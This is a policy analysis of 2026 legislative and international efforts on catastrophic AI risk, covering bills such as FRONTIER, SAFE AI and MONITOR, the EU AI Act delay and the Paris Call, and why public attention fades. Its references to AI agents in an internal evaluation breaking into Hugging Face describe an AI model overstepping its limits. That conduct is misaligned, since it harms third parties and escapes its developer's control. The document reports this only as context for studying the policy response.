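Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the bill's Republican supporters, used the Hugging Face incident to argue for it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office quotes her as saying that America must lead the world in AI, and that innovation and guardrails "are necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". On the same day, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS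 LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

By late July the House had a recent incident, a bill with sponsors from both parties and a fairly specific remedy, but it lacked time on the agenda. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in early September.

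Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a markup that month, meaning a session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also hoped to add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that House committees had approved 11 AI bills between the start of the summer and 17 September, but that none had reached the House floor. Party leaders largely control which bills get there. On 16 September Trahan and Don Beyer, also a Virginia Democrat, organised a bipartisan appeal to the leaders to act immediately, so they evidently saw the leaders as the obstacle.

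### September: three weeks in the Senate

Unlike the House sponsors, the Senate negotiators included a party leader, Republican majority leader John Thune. He was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's resignation, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

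The text of the Senate AI bill was never published, so its terms are known only from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers would have a legal duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

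A duty of care sets a goal and lets the company choose how to reach it. That suits a technology that changes every few months, but someone has to decide whether the company's precautions were reasonable. Under one version of the plan, the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The hardest question was who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had discussed the same choice in June in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its comments on a different proposal. It pointed out that a government test is only as useful as the agency's staff and tools allow. But it thought that, with only about five frontier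 labs to assess, the government might be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors that didn't yet exist.

By 11 September the senators' disagreements were public. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had used X to air concerns about the talks, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Five days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut".

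Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that Cruz said he wanted to go ahead with a joint bill, but that "we don’t yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any markup would therefore have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Cruz also blocked a Democratic bill that day.

The sequence fits Kingdon's account of agenda-setting. Coxon's post gave the senators a brief period of attention, during which they argued about what to write. The House had a finished bill with audits and incident reports, but the senators were designing a different system, and the two parties hadn't agreed on its central feature.

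An earlier delay came in the summer of 2026, when Cruz cancelled an AI markup he had scheduled for before the August recess, saying that he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. This is one of the clearest cases of displacement in the whole debate, because the same chairman moved time from one subject to another and said so. A year earlier, concern for children had helped to save state AI safety laws from the federal moratorium, but this time it delayed their federal equivalent.

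Bernie Sanders introduced his superintelligence ban on 23 September. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It can hardly have affected the other senators' negotiations, because they were stuck on much smaller questions.

### What companies and safety groups asked for

Some of the industry had opposed the June draft, but by September the largest companies were asking for federal rules. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for mandatory national requirements on 9 September. Four days later, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) liked the suggestion of placing independent monitors inside the companies and argued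 that only a law could make all of them accept it.

The companies' change of tone hurt AI-related shares and led to at least one bill. The shares fell around the world on 14 September after several of the companies' leaders called for slower development, Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports. The July statement on pacing AI, which had gathered more than 1,300 signatures from AI company employees by then, prompted the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The office of Rep. George Whitesides says the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own.

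A company can sincerely want a federal law and still want a weak one. A national law that replaces state laws gives it one set of rules to follow, and a company that already tests its models may welcome rules that make competitors do the same. A law could do both without giving the government much power.

On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In the Senate negotiators' version, the government would block the model first, and the company would then have to go to court. Whether the block or the court case comes first matters a great deal if a dangerous model is days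 from release.

Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company had been among the earliest and loudest in the industry to warn about catastrophe, so the dispute had little to do with whether the risk was real.

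A month before, 20 organisations had set out the least they would accept. Their letter of 16 September to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had three main demands, according to ARI:

- The government, and not the companies, sets binding safety standards.
- Independent auditors must examine advanced models before companies deploy them, including inside the company.
- Federal law is a floor, and states remain free to go further.

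The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. Most of these groups were not founded to campaign against human extinction. A Democrat who accepted the Senate draft would have had to explain to all of them why it overrode state laws.

The letter may have made compromise harder, but it didn't start the disagreement. Cantwell had raised her concerns a week earlier.

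### How often was competition the objection?

The table gives the main objections and conditions that people stated publicly, or that reporters attributed to them, during the June and September attempts.

| Who | Proposal | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | June draft | Preemption |
| Alliance for Secure AI | June draft | Preemption, and too little protection |
| Bullock | June draft | Preemption |
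| House Democrats' AI commission | June draft | Inadequate |
| White House | June draft | Strict requirements on companies |
| Cantwell | Senate talks | How far the bill should go |
| Klobuchar | Senate talks | Government experts must take part in testing |
| Cruz | Senate talks | No agreement between the parties |

Three of the eight concern preemption, and most of the others are about how strong the rules should be or who should apply them. None is about China. Only the White House seems to have doubted that companies should face strict duties at all. Liability hardly came up as a reason for failure, perhaps because the talks broke down before anyone had to settle it.

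Supporters mentioned competition more often than opponents did. Obernolte wanted a framework that "ensures the United States continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said the June draft would let the country set the global standard. Houchin mentioned adversaries. The Alliance for a Better Future endorsed the FRONTIER Act as protecting Americans "while preserving America's leadership in AI", in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Beall had made a similar case in April. All of them treated competition as a reason to regulate, or at least not as a reason against it.

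This probably understates the argument's influence. The industry groups that opposed the June draft may have raised China in private, as David Sacks reportedly did with Trump in May. The White House's dislike of strict rules is also hard to separate from the president's belief that whoever wins in AI wins everything. A senator who expects a veto may never write a stronger bill, and nobody would record that as an objection.

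Supporters of the 2025 moratorium had used the competition argument to defend preemption of state laws. By July 2026 Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was defending the FRONTIER Act because it offered uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. He may have been thinking only of compliance costs, but the preemption clause he was defending came from the earlier competition argument. That argument may therefore have hindered safety legislation indirectly, by keeping in the bills a provision that safety groups could not accept.

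Officials were still interested in China too. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about claims that the company's chips had reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any such diversion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists further sessions planned by the House Intelligence and Senate Banking committees. Congress was giving China a lot of time, but the FRONTIER Act had been waiting in other committees, so the hearings are weak evidence that concern about China was pushing safety bills aside.

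### What the midterm elections changed

On 3 November, voters gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. There is little evidence that the result was a verdict on AI, although the election came less than two months after Coxon's resignation and the president had just refused to slow AI development.

The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections whatever the issues are. AI was also well down Blue Rose Research's ranking of voters' concerns earlier in the year. Two months of alarming news may have moved it higher, but it started far below the cost of living. Spending by super PACs with an interest in AI reflects what donors thought was at stake and is weak evidence of why people voted as they did.

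Politicians seem to expect more from the next election. Hashim and colleagues introduce a Transformer series on 2028 in which Moran argues that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, and Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails. The series also includes a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. As with earlier polls, this doesn't show that they would choose a president because of it.

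The change of majority matters for the politics stream, whatever caused it, because Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. That should ease the problem the House sponsors had in September. Cantwell, whose concerns had complicated the Senate talks, is the obvious candidate to take over Cruz's committee. But a federal safety law will still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and Trump can veto whatever passes.

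The election also made waiting more attractive to Democrats. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the old Congress, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. A Democrat in December 2026 could accept a compromise with Cruz or wait a few weeks and negotiate from a stronger position.

### SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER

Members of Congress used the lame-duck period mostly to set out proposals for the next session. On 19 November, Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A fuller discussion draft was out by 4 December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

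| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 4 December | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | Revised version of the July bill |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democrat | Democrat; Obernolte not formally on it |
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
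| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Approval before release | No |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes |
| Liability | Developers liable for unintended actions that harm others | No comparable regime reported | No comparable regime reported |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

Some of September's disputes had narrowed by then. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whereas earlier proposals had put it in Homeland Security or a new department. All three would let the government stop a dangerous model, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. The sponsors still disagreed about who should test models, the question that had divided the Senate negotiators.

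MONITOR would create a full licensing system, with developers needing approval for every covered release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. That overstates the current practice, because the White House has intervened against particular models but its review is formally voluntary. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and depends most on the quality of the outside verifiers.

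SAFE AI would go furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally and again before public release. Testing before internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal evaluation. The bill would also make a developer liable if its model harmed a third party by doing something nobody intended. A company could still have to pay even if its model passed every test, which would give it a reason to look for dangers the tests miss.

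CAISI could also require developers to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into building them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE AI is the first of these bills to regulate speed directly, and the competition argument is strongest against limits on speed. Opponents of federal rules may have said little about China in 2026, but a serious attempt to pass SAFE AI would give them good reason to raise it.

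The bill's timetable is also awkward. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

The most striking change since June is on whether federal law should override state laws. Obernolte and Trahan began with a three-year override and narrowed it in July. The Senate negotiators still wanted an override in September, and Anthropic's draft included one in October. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

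The sponsors may have learned from June that preemption lost them more support than it won. Safety groups had made leaving it out one of their minimum terms, and after the summer's incidents it was harder to argue that states should wait for Congress. A less flattering explanation is that, because of the election, Democrats expect to hold the majority and can withhold this concession to Republicans and industry until someone offers them votes for it. Two of the three bills have only Democratic sponsors. The lack of preemption may also explain why Obernolte, who had supported it since June, hasn't formally signed on to the new FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

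Maloy's sponsorship of SAFE AI is better evidence of a real change, because a Republican backed strong federal rules without asking for preemption in exchange. But she is only one member, and a discussion draft carries little political risk for its sponsors. Preemption could easily return once the sponsors need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of Trump, who asked for it in 2025.

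## How long does attention to catastrophic risk last, and what makes it stay?

The sponsors of the three December bills were mostly writing for the Congress that meets in January 2027. By then, almost six months will have passed since the break-in at Hugging Face and about four since Jacob Coxon's resignation. Alarm usually fades before Congress passes a law, so the bills' prospects depend partly on what remains after it fades.

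### A peak and a baseline

A simple model divides attention into two parts. The baseline is what a problem gets in an ordinary month. The excess is what an event adds on top, and it halves over a fixed interval, its half-life:

*attention after t months = baseline + excess at the peak × (½)^(t ÷ half-life)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature normally holds 10 hearings a month on AI safety and an incident raises this to 50. With a half-life of three months, the excess of 40 falls to 20 after three months and 10 after six, when the legislature holds 20 hearings a month in total.

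Suppose the incident also led the legislature to set up a permanent committee, which raised the baseline to 18 hearings. Only 32 of the 50 hearings at the peak were then above that baseline. After six months that excess has fallen to 8, so the total is 26.

| Months after the event | Baseline stays at 10 | Baseline rises to 18 | Baseline stays at 10, but the half-life is about four months |
|---|---|---|---|
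| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 34 | 34 |
| 6 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| 12 | 13 | 20 | 15 |
| 24 | 10 | 18 | 11 |

In the middle case, the baseline stays eight hearings a month higher. In the case in the last column, there is no lasting effect, and people just lose interest more slowly. The two cases look the same after three months and differ by only about two hearings after six. That is too early to tell them apart, because if hearings came at random at an average of 25 a month, the count would typically vary by about five in either direction. Telling them apart would take a year or two without another incident.

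Repeated incidents can make a temporary rise in attention look permanent. If a new incident added 40 hearings every six months, the count would eventually swing between about 23 and 63, with an average just under 40. That average looks like a much higher baseline, but the count would fall back to 10 once the incidents stopped.

Real attention is less regular than the model. A fifth incident may bore people who were alarmed by the first, or it may convince people who had dismissed the earlier ones as flukes. The model is still useful for restating older theories. Downs thought that a problem in his final stage gets more attention than it did before anyone was alarmed, which in the model means that the baseline usually rises a little.

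### Earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He coded testimony at congressional hearings for features such as the witness's affiliation and tone. In his model, the attention a disaster gets depends on media coverage, the damage and deaths, how widely the harm spreads, how many people mobilise to talk about it, and their attitude to existing policy.

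The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Lecture slides on the book from MIT OpenCourseWare give the main subject of testimony in each case.

| | Hearings about a specific disaster | Other hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Disaster relief | The national earthquake programme |
| Hurricanes | Disaster relief | Disaster relief |

Immediately after a disaster, witnesses on both earthquakes and hurricanes talked about relief. When there was no recent disaster to discuss, earthquake witnesses talked instead about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress created in 1977 to support research and safer building. Hurricane witnesses still talked about relief.

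According to a class summary from MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland's explanation is that earthquake policy had a broader and more cohesive coalition behind it than hurricane policy did, and that this coalition pressed for measures to reduce damage in advance. After a hurricane, Congress mainly paid to repair what the storm had destroyed, and the next storm started the same discussion again.

Organised experts and a permanent programme, whichever came first, seem to have kept earthquakes on the agenda between disasters. But the comparison doesn't prove that the coalition made the difference. The earthquake programme pays for research, so it helps support the experts who return to Congress to defend it. Hurricanes also arrive with some warning and earthquakes don't, so legislators face a different problem.

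Oil spills show how a law can outlast attention to the disaster that prompted it. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989 and ended what the bookseller Woodslane, in a book description, calls a "fourteen-year logjam". Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The act required oil tankers to have double hulls and gave shipowners until 2015 to replace the last single-hulled ones. By then, probably few people outside Alaska were still thinking about the spill, but the deadline still applied.

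The spill had covered beaches and killed birds in front of television cameras. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 left much less to see, and opponents of nuclear power and the industry drew opposite lessons from it. Opponents said that a reactor had partly melted, while the industry pointed out that the containment building had held. An event can mobilise a policy's defenders as well as its critics, because groups that benefit from the policy have to explain the event away.

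The break-in at Hugging Face resembles Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez*. It harmed another company, but most people never saw any damage, and much of its importance comes from what it suggests could happen next time.

### Nuclear power

Baumgartner and Jones offer a different account of how a change lasts. In their study of American nuclear power, they coded the titles of magazine articles over many decades as favourable, critical or neutral, and tracked congressional hearings over the same period. Coverage was mostly favourable in the 1950s and had turned critical by the early 1970s. Hearings multiplied, and committees that had never dealt with nuclear power began to hold them.

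In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry, and gave regulation to a new body. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee through which the industry's supporters had controlled legislation. After 1978, utilities ordered no reactors for about thirty years, and they cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

The critical coverage, the new institutions and the last reactor orders all came before Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have caused them, though it may have contributed to later cancellations. By March 1979 nuclear power had already lost its protected position, and many committees and groups were ready to use the accident. Regulators then required emergency plans for the area within ten miles of each plant, and the industry set up its own inspection body before the end of the year. An accident in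 1959 would probably have gone to the joint committee, whose members had strong reasons to play it down.

A simpler explanation for the reactors that were never built is economic. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973 while the cost of building plants rose steeply, and utilities might have stopped ordering them even if the public had supported nuclear power. Political opposition raised some of those costs by causing delays, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The evidence that new institutions kept attention on nuclear safety is stronger than the evidence that they stopped construction.

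Later research has made scholars more cautious about single events. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* stresses that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas. DeLeo and colleagues found that policy windows tend to open after experience has built up. If they are right, the *Exxon Valdez* spill is a poor model for AI, because it ended a 14-year argument in Congress over a bill whose main parts already existed.

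### What was left of the 2023 alarm

Concern about AI catastrophe has already surged once. In Couaran and colleagues' data on news coverage, the emphasis on risk had fallen below its early 2023 level by the second half of 2025, so by this measure the surge produced no lasting increase.

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Both institutes survived, but their governments took "safety" out of their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Both continued to test models, but they fared very differently after the name changes.

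The British institute's funding has been growing. In October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the funding to the year's security incidents at those two companies.

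The Treasury also argued on economic grounds that the country would get the benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats, and that the spending would give investors confidence. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted Britain to lead the world "in AI safety and security". Schiff found this kind of hybrid argument in American documents, but the British version was accompanied by a budget.

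The institute also gets ministers' attention on its own. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute's directors had just written to him, and he read out parts of their letter. They warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors also told him that existing safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach a deal on AI in 2027.

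This looks much like what Birkland's earthquake experts did when they gave Congress something to discuss between earthquakes. The case is ambiguous because a week earlier someone had attacked the computers of Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped. But the letter was about AI systems improving themselves, a subject the attack was unlikely to bring to mind. Without such an institute, a prime minister might have talked only about hackers.

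The American centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at roughly £60 million, so the new £120 million equals about two years' funding. The American centre could get less than $10 million, because the agreement behind the 2026 budget provides "up to $10,000,000", as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. That is about half of one per cent of the money for NIST, the centre's parent agency. Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

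The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safe particular AI systems are, and in August members of Congress started asking why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could happen, since a president who pays attention to the centre's work also has more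 reason to interfere with it.

The centre was also renamed again after Trump's order on "Super Intelligence", becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its work has continued. In late October, Scale AI published a test from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as a way for agencies to judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. That goes beyond hacking, the only criterion for which models the June order covers.

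Congress could make the centre harder to neglect by establishing it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill to do this. The bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, which would be the centre's fourth name. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

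Even the centre's supporters in Congress use the language of competition. In an April 2026 letter, House members asked for full funding of NIST's work on AI testing and security, describing it as critical to keeping "the United States' edge" (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). People in Britain also defended safety work as a contribution to national strength, and the British government then paid for more of it. The American centre was still waiting for full funding, so the argument alone doesn't decide whether an institution thrives.

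### What competitiveness did to the EU's AI Act

The European Union had a law in place before it turned towards competitiveness. The AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages over the following years. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the European Commission on why Europe was falling behind the United States and China. He counted the AI Act among the rules that burdened European technology companies. A year later he called for a pause before the next large group of duties, which covered "high-risk" uses of AI.

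In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the European Parliament and national governments adopted it in June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before high-risk duties were due to start.

| Part of the AI Act | Previous start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as software for hiring or credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
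| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The new dates for high-risk systems come from Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. It gives August 2026 as the previous start for both groups, but the original act allowed an extra year for AI in products. The date of the new ban comes from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The blog Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the enforcement date for the rules on general-purpose models didn't change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

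The delay had other reasons besides competitiveness. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the aims as reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with problems in carrying out the act. One problem was that companies were supposed to follow technical standards that weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to let companies have the standards before the duties began. An official who didn't care about China could have supported a delay for that reason, though perhaps a shorter one.

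The duties that moved mostly fall outside the safety frame. They are meant to stop AI from discriminating against job applicants or misjudging borrowers, although the high-risk list also includes AI that helps to run critical infrastructure. The act deals with catastrophe mainly through its rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models have to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

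In Europe, the push for competitiveness delayed rules about discrimination but left the rules about catastrophe on schedule. A likely reason is that the high-risk duties apply to thousands of European businesses, while the rules for the most capable models apply to a few developers, most of them American. European companies therefore had much more to gain from delaying the high-risk duties.

The legal form of the rules also mattered. Trump ended Biden's testing requirements with a signature, while the Commission needed eight months and the agreement of both the Parliament and the national governments, and got only a postponement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the postponement as a broad pause in regulation. A separate proposal to loosen the EU's privacy and data laws moved more slowly. Governments put off a vote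 on it in late June because they disagreed about its content, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

A law is still less secure than it looks, because legislators who postponed a deadline a few days before it arrived can do so again in 2027. Companies that expect another delay have little reason to prepare.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies paid little attention to catastrophe at President Macron's Paris summit in February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussion of risk there as "not so much deprioritised as excised". On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted another meeting in Paris that produced a declaration on AI safety, the Paris Call, in which the signatories named loss of control as a danger.

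The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) has three main parts. Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the findings that aren't sensitive. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Everyone promises to share warnings about serious incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

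Some of these promises go further than the American laws that have passed. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to be able to shut a model down, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. But the declaration sets no deadlines, penalties or limits on acceptable risk, and it creates no organisation to check compliance. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

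The declaration also commits its signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This could matter in the EU, where such authorities exist. It adds little for an American company at home, because Congress hasn't given any agency the job of setting binding standards for frontier models.

Sources disagree about who signed. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. That count leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States didn't sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks force.

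A declaration like this can still help advocates, who can quote it to the companies that signed. It builds on commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so some of the wording survived the period of low attention in between. But the United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, and attention still fell within two years.

### Which gains could outlast the alarm

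Of the arrangements in force in late 2026, those with the most legal force are older than the year's incidents.

| | Staff | Money | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | More than 100 at the AI Office, on all its tasks | Commission budget | Binding, with large fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Established research teams | £120 million extra | A research body and not a regulator |
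| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Small, with no permanent head | Up to $10 million a year | No law of its own |
| White House review of models | Existing agencies | None with the order | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Four officials in charge | No budget announced at its launch | None by statute |
| Paris Call | None of its own | None promised | None |

The EU passed its rules in 2024, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026 because the act had set that date two years earlier. The state safety laws, also binding, date from 2025. The incidents of 2026 led mostly to funding in Britain and voluntary arrangements elsewhere. The British funding is probably the most solid of these gains, because the AI Security Institute can use it to hire people and build tests that will still exist after news coverage fades. But a later chancellor can cut the budget. *Letter to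 Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) also notes that the institute sits within a government department, so ministers can probably reorganise it without a new law from Parliament.

The White House review has weaker formal protection. It depends on a president who thinks the warnings are exaggerated, and his successor could end it as easily as he ended Biden's rules. Its best protection may be the banks and infrastructure companies that get early access to powerful models under the June order. If they rely on that access to repair their systems, they will have a reason to defend the review, much as earthquake researchers defend their programme.

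It is too early to know whether the baseline has risen. Birkland, Baumgartner and Jones had decades of hearings to study, but only about four and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in on 21 July and the first days of December. In the invented example, a higher baseline and a slower fade differ by less than one hearing a month after that long. The real data are harder to interpret, because Coxon's resignation, California's lawsuit and the November outages each renewed the alarm before it had faded. A quiet 2027 would be more informative than another year of incidents, since it would show who keeps working on the problem when nothing has gone wrong recently.
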